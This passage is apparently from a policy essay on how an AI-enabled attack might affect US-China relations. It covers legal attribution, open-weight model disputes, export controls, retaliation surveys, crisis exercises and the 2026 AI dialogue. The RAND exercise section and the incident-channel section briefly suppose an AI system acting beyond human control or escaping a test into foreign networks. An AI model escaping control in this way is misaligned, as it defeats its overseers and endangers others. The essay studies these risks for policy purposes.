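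If China were the victim, it could cite its existing warnings about American AI in accusing the United States. In September 2026 its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, though he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Six months earlier, responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to help look for flaws in China's power grids, a foreign ministry spokeswoman called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*). If a criminal gang then used an American model to cut off power to a Chinese city, Chinese leaders would be hard to persuade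 that the gang had acted alone.

### When a state is responsible for private conduct

International law does not make a state responsible for everything its companies and citizens do. The main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under Article 8, private conduct counts as an act of a state if those involved acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

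The International Court of Justice set a demanding test of control in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had paid, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support was itself unlawful, but that the contras' abuses were not American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

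The judgment also covers something rather like an AI model, a manual on guerrilla warfare that the CIA had given the contras. The manual advised them, among other things, how to "neutralise" local officials. The court ruled that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by handing it out, but did not treat what the contras did after reading it as American conduct. The developer of an open-weight model is further removed from the crime than the CIA was, because it publishes the model for everyone, usually for ordinary purposes, and does not know who the attackers are.

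Publishing a model that others misuse would therefore probably not make the attack an act of the developer's state. India would need evidence that Chinese officials had instructed or controlled the five attackers, and identifying the company that trained their model would not provide it. Chinese state ownership of the company would make little difference, because owning a company does not give a state control over what strangers do with the company's product.

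A state can also break the law by failing to act. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. It said every state has a duty not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. This duty, known as due diligence, requires reasonable effort rather than success. A state breaches it only if it knew or should have known about the danger and could have acted.

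The duty fits a commercial model better than an open-weight one, though political blame would probably fall more heavily on the open-weight model's home country. An attacker who uses a commercial model may get help from computers on American soil until the day of the attack. If the company had reported the plot to American officials and they had ignored it, India would have a fairly strong case against the United States. The Chinese open-weight model ran on a laptop in India, where Chinese officials could neither see it nor switch it off.

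The opposing view is that a state's duty begins before publication. Its supporters can cite a 1941 arbitration decision about fumes from a private Canadian smelter that had damaged farms in the United States. The tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury of this kind in another, and Canada had to pay damages. On this view, if a government knows from safety tests that a model could help amateurs make a pathogen, it should stop the company from publishing the model. Since nobody can recall the model later, the government can exercise care only before release.

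This argument has some merit, and it would be stronger if tests had identified a specific danger and the government had ignored them. But unlike fumes, a model causes deaths only if someone decides to use it for that. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. France, Germany and Japan say that it is, while the United States and Britain have doubted it, so Washington would find it awkward to accuse Beijing of a breach. American companies have published powerful open models too. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that China's military used one of Meta's, although its licence prohibited this.

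A successful claim would justify compensation and proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a trade commitment, but not the use of force. It could also take decades. The Corfu Channel dispute arose in 1946, and Albania and Britain did not settle it until 1992. A government that wants to punish a rival can act much faster by banning its software or ending voluntary cooperation, neither of which normally requires proof that the rival broke the law.

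### The dispute over open-weight models in 2026

The United States was considering measures against Chinese AI models before anyone could connect them with a mass killing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI attracted American customers with Kimi K3, a cheap open-weight model that performed almost as well as the best American ones. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials discussed issuing security warnings and limiting government purchases. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. Other proposals would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill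 to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

By mid-November the administration had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models. It was considering a milder plan to make American firms say on their websites that they used Chinese AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials hoped to discourage such use without angering American companies or Beijing. The Chinese embassy replied that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". Chinese experts had earlier attributed talk of a ban to American anxiety about losing a monopoly, according to Zhang (2026) in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*.

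These proposals are mostly about competition, dependence on Chinese suppliers and the alleged copying of American models. An attack would give their supporters a far stronger argument for measures they already wanted, much as September 11 helped Bush leave the ABM Treaty. A ban would still be hard to pass. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Just Security argued that ending American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Tech Policy Press also opposed bans, but argued that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. That seems the most sensible position, provided that developers do this before they publish their models.

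Governments have much more power over models that stay on a company's servers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreigner, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

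China proposed its own controls on 16 October. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export list, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would cover restricted models that companies install abroad, but not models that foreigners use through a website or app. The commerce ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Officials called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on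 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

The exemptions matter most for an AI-enabled attack. They would leave technology that is already public through open-source releases outside the controls and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The licensing could create a legal risk for China, because officials who had to approve a release would find it harder to say afterwards that they did not know about the model. A Chinese government that wanted to avoid blame would either test such models carefully or avoid having to approve them.

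Some researchers think that the shared danger from open-weight models could bring the United States and China together. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, proposes that the United States monitor online forums for people working on dangerous biological models, and keep open the option of exchanging findings with China. He also wants common standards for screening the private development of harmful biological agents, with China invited to take part. He reasons that the risk from open models belongs to no single state. This is true, but after an attack people would soon associate the model with a particular country.

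Both of his ideas are realistic because neither asks a government to stop its companies from publishing. But they would not help much in a dispute over which model the attackers used. For that, Washington and Beijing would need to agree in advance on how companies preserve records after an attack, who may see them, and how experts from both countries would compare a seized model with published ones. Such an agreement would cost little, but each government would have to accept that the evidence might show that the model came from one of its own companies.

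## Survey experiments and crisis exercises

An agreement on how to compare evidence would have to hold despite public anger after an attack, and the leaders asked to keep it would probably never have handled anything similar. Researchers have studied both problems using hypothetical attacks. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign people to slightly different versions of an attack scenario and compare what each group wants done. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the change in the scenario. In a crisis exercise, a small number of people play leaders or advisers and respond to a scenario that unfolds in stages.

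### Deaths and the demand for retaliation

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, recruited 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel and showed most of them a fake television report of a terrorist attack on a railway. The terrorists used either a cyberattack or conventional means, and they either derailed a train, killing seven passengers, or stole tens of millions of dollars through passengers' credit cards. One group saw no report. All respondents then rated their support for missile strikes and cyberattacks against those responsible on a scale from 1 to 6.

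| Average support for retaliation | United States | Britain | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that killed seven | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 |
| Conventional attack that killed seven | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 |
| Cyberattack that stole money | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 |
| Conventional attack that stole money | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 |
| No report shown | 3.45 | 2.61 | 4.23 |

The researchers concluded that the public wants retaliation as strongly after a cyberattack as after conventional terrorism only if the cyberattack kills people. After adjusting for politics, age and similar traits, they found that support for retaliation was 0.39 points lower after the cyber theft than after the deadly conventional attack. It was only 0.15 points lower after the deadly cyberattack, a gap that could be due to chance.

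These effects are modest. Nationality made a much larger difference, since Israelis scored 1.4 points higher than Britons after watching the same deadly conventional attack. Among Americans, no difference between kinds of attack was statistically significant. People who had seen no report wanted retaliation about as much as those who had watched a report of an attack that killed seven people. A follow-up with 737 people suggested that those who saw no report had imagined an attack with many casualties, so many people apparently have a response to terrorism in mind before an attack happens.

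In this experiment, anger explained part of the demand for retaliation, but anxiety and a sense of threat did not. *Terrified or Enraged?*, an experiment with 5,499 Americans, encouraged different emotions in people who had read about terrorism and also found that anger increased support for retaliation. Shandler and colleagues cite research in which anger made people more willing to punish outsiders who merely resembled the attackers. After an AI-enabled attack with no known culprit, an angry public might therefore support retaliating against a country it already disliked.

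In a survey of almost 1,100 Americans, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found less support for retaliating after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same damage to critical infrastructure. When thousands died, 42% were willing to retaliate with airstrikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one, they wrote in Good Authority, a political science website. They suggested that Americans might be unable to picture a cyberattack on the scale of September 11. They also noted that the culprit would be harder to identify, and that deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later.

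The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Viewers of the railway reports knew that terrorists were responsible, whereas airstrikes and nuclear attacks suggest a state, which could hit back much harder. A gap that could be due to chance may also be real, and when Shandler and colleagues combined the deadly and non-deadly versions, cyberattacks led to less support for retaliation. Even so, a president who wanted to respond to a lethal cyberattack with bombing would start with the support of 42% of Americans, before making any public case for it.

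Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, gave Americans descriptions of cyberattacks that varied several details at once, including the damage and the culprit. Respondents generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, but accepted harsher measures as deaths and economic losses rose. According to Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory*, billions of dollars in damage justified about the same retaliation as several deaths, and the researchers found "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks. The first death is therefore less likely to be a firm threshold, and public pressure could build before statisticians had counted the victims of a hospital attack.

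Respondents wanted harsher retaliation against terrorist groups and state agencies than against individuals or civilian hackers. A ransomware gang that killed hundreds of people would be hard to place in either category, so whether a government called its members terrorists or criminals could affect how much force the public would accept.

### Whom respondents would punish

In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, support for retaliation fell as the identity of the attacker became less certain. But respondents gave friendly countries more benefit of the doubt than rivals, and they relied on their existing opinion of the suspected country when the evidence was unclear. Americans could therefore demand action against China but favor patience with France on the same weak evidence.

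Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed future army officers instead of the general public. They told 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point about an attack in Somalia that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. Depending on the version, the attacker was Iran's army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or one with no named sponsor, and used either ordinary weapons or a cyberattack. Each cadet chose one response from a list that ran from doing nothing to an armed attack on a state.

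When Iran's army was responsible, 27% of the cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran, compared with only 7% when the Iranian-sponsored group was responsible. Although 71% of the cadets in the latter case thought the group's ties to Iran were strong, most preferred to hit the group itself. One explained that an attack on Iran would have "much broader consequences". The most common word stem in the cadets' explanations was "proport", as in "proportional".

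The study also reports that 41% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5% after an armed attack. The method partly explains this gap, because a cadet told of an armed attack by Iran's army could not choose anything more severe than an armed attack on Iran, which counted as proportional. Still, 54% escalated after a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, more than the 43% that random answers would have produced. About a third of all cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with ordinary weapons, though mostly not against a government.

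The most worrying result is that 58% of the 245 cadets who read about the unsponsored group thought a state was behind it, though the scenario named none. Forty-four named Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia. Their only evidence was a statement that the attackers had crossed the Somali border. It is reassuring that only 8% wanted to attack the state they suspected, but the attack had caused only 12 casualties, and nobody knows whether they would be as careful after 2,000 deaths.

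Respondents in these experiments were not told that AI had helped the attackers. A researcher could cheaply test whether this matters by describing the same epidemic to everyone, varying only the country where the attackers' AI model was developed, and asking whom the government should punish. If support for sanctions on China rose when the model was Chinese, respondents would be blaming China for the attackers' use of a model that anyone could download.

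### Destroying a terrorist weapons site

A government might also learn that an attack is being prepared and have to decide how far to go to stop it. In a study published in 2013, Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist target. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) describes one of its scenarios, in which al-Qaeda had a nuclear laboratory in Syria. About one in five respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both kinds were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed.

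Press and colleagues concluded that the American public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and cares mainly about whether they work. If so, public moral unease would do little to restrain a president who said that only an extreme measure could prevent a second epidemic. But the target in their survey, a secret nuclear laboratory, is unusually simple. Biologists can move to another building, and a strike would not destroy other copies of an open-weight model.

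Later work suggests that such preferences are not very stable. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, reports that Americans' views on nuclear use can shift with the arguments they encounter in the press. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on experiments that began in 2019, finds "no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war". Respondents' choices varied with the context, their way of thinking and personal quirks, and there is little reason to think leaders are more uniform.

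### How far opinion binds leaders

According to research summarised in *Responding to Uncertainty*, an earlier study by Hedgecock and Sukin, public support may encourage a government to use force and opposition may restrain it. India showed restraint after the Mumbai attacks but launched an air strike after the less deadly Pulwama bombing, which suggests that leaders still have a good deal of freedom in how they respond.

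American opinion was evenly split after the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence used a software company's updates to get into US government agencies. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 42% of Americans preferred offensive retaliation, by hacking or by physical means, and 42% preferred sanctions. More than two-thirds would have wanted offensive retaliation if Russian agents had stolen similar data in person. In April 2021 President Biden imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. A stronger or weaker response would probably have caused him little trouble at home.

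Leaders also help shape the public opinion that is supposed to constrain them. Shandler and colleagues cite a finding that Americans become more willing to retaliate after a cyberattack when both political parties agree on who was responsible. In securitization theory's terms, surveys measure how ready an audience is to accept a claim that no leader has yet made. They are better for identifying what the public would tolerate than for predicting what a government will do.

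This is even truer of China and Russia, whose leaders face no competitive elections and control much of what the public hears about an attack. Chinese leaders worry about nationalist anger, but they can often calm or encourage it. The respondents in the experiments described here were all American, British or Israeli.

### Allies without enough vaccine

In January 2005, research centres at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and Johns Hopkins University ran an exercise in Washington called Atlantic Storm. Former ministers and other senior figures played the leaders of the United States, Canada and several European countries. Madeleine Albright, a former secretary of state, played the American president, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, who had recently led the WHO, played its director-general.

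In the scenario, the leaders had gathered for a summit when they learned that terrorists had released smallpox in several cities in Europe and North America. Some countries had enough vaccine for everyone, while others could cover only a small part of their population. Turkey, which had an outbreak and very little vaccine, asked its allies for help.

The players wanted to cooperate but could not agree on how much vaccine each country should give up or who should decide. Those whose countries had large stocks had to consider their own voters, who might be the next to fall ill. Players also disagreed about whether to vaccinate whole populations or only people near known cases, which would have left more doses to share. They also discussed closing borders. Several looked to the WHO for direction, but it had few doses of its own and no power to order governments to share theirs.

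The organisers concluded that leaders needed to understand such attacks beforehand, that the WHO's powers and budget did not match what governments expected of it, and that countries needed more vaccine. The biosecurity experts who designed the exercise held the same views, so the agreement is unsurprising. Later events supported the exercise's main result, however. During COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine, and in March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia, a friendly country.

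Atlantic Storm had no Russian or Chinese players. The friendly governments in the exercise agreed completely about who the enemy was but still quarrelled over a scarce medicine. A shared enemy would therefore not be enough to unite even allies after an engineered epidemic, and rivals would quarrel over medicine too, in addition to their existing disputes.

### Exercises at the summits and in Munich

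Most crisis exercises use retired officials because serving leaders have little time and do not want to reveal their plans. The Nuclear Security Summits were an exception. In Washington in April 2016, leaders discussed a scenario in which terrorists had obtained radioactive material from a medical facility through hidden websites and might use drones to spread it over a city. Xi Jinping and Narendra Modi attended the summit, but Vladimir Putin did not. At the 2014 summit, the Dutch hosts showed leaders films about a fictional plot and asked them to choose between possible responses.

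Governments published very little about what the leaders decided in 2016, so outsiders can't tell whether Obama and Xi would have shared evidence or closed their borders. The organisers mainly wanted leaders to take the threat seriously and see that they would need one another. The discussion may have achieved that, but it provides very little evidence of how the same leaders would behave in a crisis.

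The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, has run a series of exercises with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of leaders and security experts. In the 2021 scenario, terrorists released an engineered monkeypox virus in a fictional country, and the resulting pandemic killed about 270 million people. NTI concluded that the world needed a better way to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin and proposed a new UN mechanism to do so.

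The exercise set its fictional attack in May 2022. A real outbreak of mpox, as the disease is now called, spread through Europe and North America that same month, and people online claimed the exercise proved it had been planned. NTI had to explain that it had no reason to think anyone had engineered the real virus. After a real attack, a hostile government could use an old American exercise in the same way, just as Russians who blamed the West for the Crocus City Hall attack used the American warning about it.

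Severance, O’Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, describe the exercise closest to the biological scenario. Fourteen experts and former officials met in Munich in February 2025, with a former US energy secretary and a former German ambassador as chairs. The scenario had three stages:

1. On 15 July 2026, doctors have found about 55,000 cases of an unusual virus in 13 countries, and 821 people have died. Scientists see signs of genetic engineering.
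2. By 12 August nearly 10,000 people have died. Investigators identify the attackers as KILL-9, an apocalyptic group that had posed as a biotechnology start-up, and confirm that it used AI tools to design the virus.
3. By August 2027 more than 60 million people have died. Countries are distributing a vaccine that AI helped to develop, and an international commission is investigating what happened.

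In the final stage the participants acted as members of the commission and recommended ways to prevent another attack. Nobody favoured waiting to see how the risk developed. They thought the most promising measure was managed access, under which people must show a legitimate need before they can use the most powerful biological design tools. They were less confident in software that screens those tools' output for dangerous designs, and one said that current versions "aren't very good". They showed little interest in entirely new international regimes but did want an official forum where governments could discuss the risks.

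Severance and colleagues recommended research on safeguards, national institutes for AI safety, a global platform for sharing good practice, and more use of AI in defence against disease. NTI was already running an international forum on AI and biology, so the call for a global platform was partly an argument for NTI's own work. Two of the 14 participants came from Twist Bioscience, a gene-synthesis company, and the group praised that industry's voluntary screening as a model for AI developers. The praise may be deserved, but health officials from poor countries might have chosen a different model.

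The scenario also left out the most divisive problem, which is how to respond while the United States and China blame each other. KILL-9 had no state sponsor, investigators identified it within a month, and its compound contained proof that it had used AI. Two participants worked for Chinese institutions, Tsinghua University and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, but they sat on the same commission as the Americans and did not play a rival government. The exercise gives some grounds for hope that experts from both countries can agree on technical safeguards, but little evidence about whether their governments would accept them.

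### A cyberattack with no clear author

An exercise in *Infinite Potential*, a series on advanced AI by the American research organisation RAND, focused on who was to blame for a cyberattack that disrupted infrastructure across the United States. The players, acting as senior US national security officials, did not know whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI system beyond human control was responsible.

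The players' options depended heavily on who or what was responsible. If it was a hostile state, the United States would want to deter another attack and might retaliate. If an AI system was acting on its own, the United States would need help from other countries, including rivals, to find and shut down the computers running it. Threatening China would be useful in the first case but harmful in the second. In the meantime, officials could restore power and protect other networks, which made sense in either case.

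RAND's organisers recommended better tools for analysing AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and communication channels set up before a crisis. These proposals are sensible, but almost any cyber exercise would probably have led to them. The more useful result is that uncertainty about the culprit can favour cooperation for a time, because a government that may need a rival's help has a reason to delay accusing it. In practice, though, politicians and newspapers would make accusations from the first day.

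### Where the two methods agree

Surveys and exercises both suggest that people are cautious after cyberattacks. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes wargames and a survey of 800 people. About 52% of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose mild diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred to escalate with offensive operations. Wargame players acting as decision-makers in Beijing also preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. *What Do We Know about Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019), which also draws on simulations and surveys, suggests that cyber operations can give governments an outlet short of war.

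This caution may not extend to an attack that kills several hundred people. Most of the games involved the kind of hacking that states already do to one another, and the surveys that included deaths found more support for force. The cadets were also more willing to respond to a cyberattack with weapons than the Monkey Cage respondents were to escalate, perhaps because the casualties included American soldiers and perhaps because cadets are more hawkish than civilians.

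The surveys and exercises also both found that attribution matters. Survey respondents wanted less retaliation when they were unsure who was responsible, and RAND's players could not choose a strategy until they had some idea. The surveys also showed, as the exercises mostly did not, that people are quick to blame an unknown attacker's work on a country they already distrust. Officials in an exercise learn about the evidence from a facilitator, but real officials would have only their own agencies to rely on, some of which might share the public's suspicions.

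Surveys and exercises have nearly opposite weaknesses. A survey can isolate the effect of one change, such as seven deaths instead of a theft, because hundreds of people answer each version. But respondents have no responsibility for what follows, and no adviser warns them that the enemy will retaliate. In an exercise, one player's decision changes the problem for everybody else, as when a country keeps its vaccine and its neighbour considers closing the border. However, Atlantic Storm was a single run with a dozen or so chosen players, and it might have ended differently with someone else in Albright's place.

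Repeating a wargame lets researchers compare groups that faced different conditions. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a repeated wargame about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons with 580 players, which separated two effects that one run with 14 players could not have. Fear about the weaknesses of a country's own nuclear systems did not push players to use nuclear weapons early. Overconfidence in their ability to hack the enemy's systems was more dangerous.

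Neither method has properly tested whether an AI-enabled attack would unite rival powers. The surveys measured how people wanted to punish attackers, but not whether they would accept Chinese investigators in an American laboratory or the sharing of an American company's records with Beijing. The exercises either left rivals out or gave everyone the same job. A better test would have American and Chinese officials play their own governments, give each side different pieces of the evidence, and repeat the exercise with the attack traced to an American model, to a Chinese model, and to no identifiable model. Both governments would hesitate to send serving officials, since each would reveal to the other how it behaves in a crisis. Retired officials could play first, and serving officials could then use whatever they agreed on as a draft.

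## What governments have agreed and said by late 2026

Serving American and Chinese officials began talking about AI again in 2026, though neither government has said that the talks covered how to handle an attack. Their previous official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but official talks on AI risks then lapsed.

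MacCarthy and Schonander trace their revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their defences. None of them was Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

### Three summits in seven months

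President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". His statement is the clearest sign that fear of terrorists and criminals helped restart the talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and gave no details of what it would cover.

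Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took place after about eighteen. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade, and their teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Chinese state news agency gave no further details.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. The seventh was a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used almost the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but it wrote "by November" and called the technology "super intelligence",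 Trump's preferred term. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the New York talks as the first.

Trump and Xi seemed to want different things on AI when they met on 24 September. Hours before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

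Trump had moved a little by 19 November, when he and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to hold the technology back. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced a more specific agreement the next day, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

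China's account was again vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention a military agreement, guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have met quietly, or both governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Either way, the dialogue does not yet seem to have a regular schedule.

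### Whether an attack would trigger the incident channel

In September the two governments agreed to establish the incident channel, but nothing they have published shows that it is open and working. EconoTimes found that public statements did not specify who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. That arrangement suits accidents. If an American model escaped from a test and entered Chinese computers, Washington would probably learn of it first and could warn Beijing. After a terrorist attack, however, the country attacked might know more than the country where the model was made. If a gang used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals, American investigators would hold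 the evidence, and Chinese officials might know nothing about it.

The phrase "AI incidents" is broad enough to cover such an attack, so the United States could use the channel to ask China for help, but China has not promised to answer. The two governments might not use the channel in the first months of an engineered epidemic, because nobody would yet know that AI had played a part.

A more useful agreement could be modelled on one that the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless, so both sides knew what to report and what to do next. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues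 that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria of this kind for AI, and that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Bessent and He are economic officials, but responding to an attack would require people who know about disease, computer forensics and criminal investigation. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. MacCarthy and Schonander want both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts, so that the two sides address the same issues.

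Police cooperation on drug cases, another item on China's September list, may be more useful after an attack. American and Chinese police had recently caught dozens of suspects in the two countries by working together on several cases. If the attackers were criminals living in China, officers who already knew one another would probably get an arrest sooner than diplomats using an untested channel.

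### The case for cooperation

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Four participants discussed attacks by non-state actors in a set of essays written before the official dialogue resumed. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, made three proposals:

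1. Common safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on what they will tell users about cyber, chemical and biological weapons. These would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which attackers choose whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards.
2. Shared information about people who try to misuse models, such as their questions, their behaviour and possibly their identities.
3. Emergency hotlines, so that if attackers in one country made their work look like the other's, the two governments could establish the truth before they retaliated.

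The hotline would be the easiest to set up, and the September agreement is a partial step towards it. It would help most if the accused government was innocent and could prove it. But Chinese officials who had nothing to do with an attack might be unable to prove that quickly, and American officials might not believe them.

Sharing information about suspects could prevent an attack, as the American warnings to Russia and Iran might have done. But governments would disagree about who counts as a suspect. American companies would have good reason to ask what China planned to do with a user's name, given how it used the ETIM listing against Uighurs. Chan suggests sharing limited information about specific attempts, which would reduce the risk of such misuse if companies removed the names of people who had not planned violence.

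Common guidelines would work best for models that people use through a company's servers. They would do less for open-weight models, which are also a serious problem for Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against using the talks to press China to restrict open models. They argue that China would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies, and that the United States encourages open models too. They would welcome joint research on making open models safer. Both governments might accept that, but research so far has not solved the problem.

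The essays also disagree about whether cooperation against terrorists can be kept separate from the rest of the relationship. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese authors, thinks it largely can. He argues that neither country would have to limit its own AI development, because the aim would be to keep the most dangerous abilities from third parties. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals but doubts they are enough. He notes that computers and biology laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier, and that governments have never agreed on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. He expects such efforts to succeed only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence both can accept.

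Past behaviour supports each of them in part. Russia and the West finished a cybercrime treaty during the war in Ukraine, which supports Zheng's view. But in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled military talks and suspended cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime and legal assistance. A quarrel over Taiwan could close the channels that investigators needed after an AI-enabled attack, even if the attack had nothing to do with Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi again asked the United States to avoid "major disruptions" over the island.

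### Conditions from Chinese experts

Qi Haotian, the other Chinese author, sets three conditions for cooperation. It should deal with particular dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or pathogen design, without requiring agreement on political values. It should proceed in small steps, starting with similar safeguards in each country, technical exchanges and joint scenario discussions. It should not obstruct ordinary uses of AI or leave poorer countries further behind.

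The first two would suit most American negotiators. The third could cause a dispute after an attack, because the United States might want to restrict the spread of capable models and China could object that this would harm development. Both sides could be sincere and still suspect the other of protecting its own companies.

*China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that other Chinese scholars took similar positions around the time of the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, including joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods of testing models, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into procedures that the United States had defined alone. These scholars do not speak for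 the government, but their views suggest that Beijing would be more likely to join an investigation if it had helped design the procedure than if Washington sent it a list of demands.

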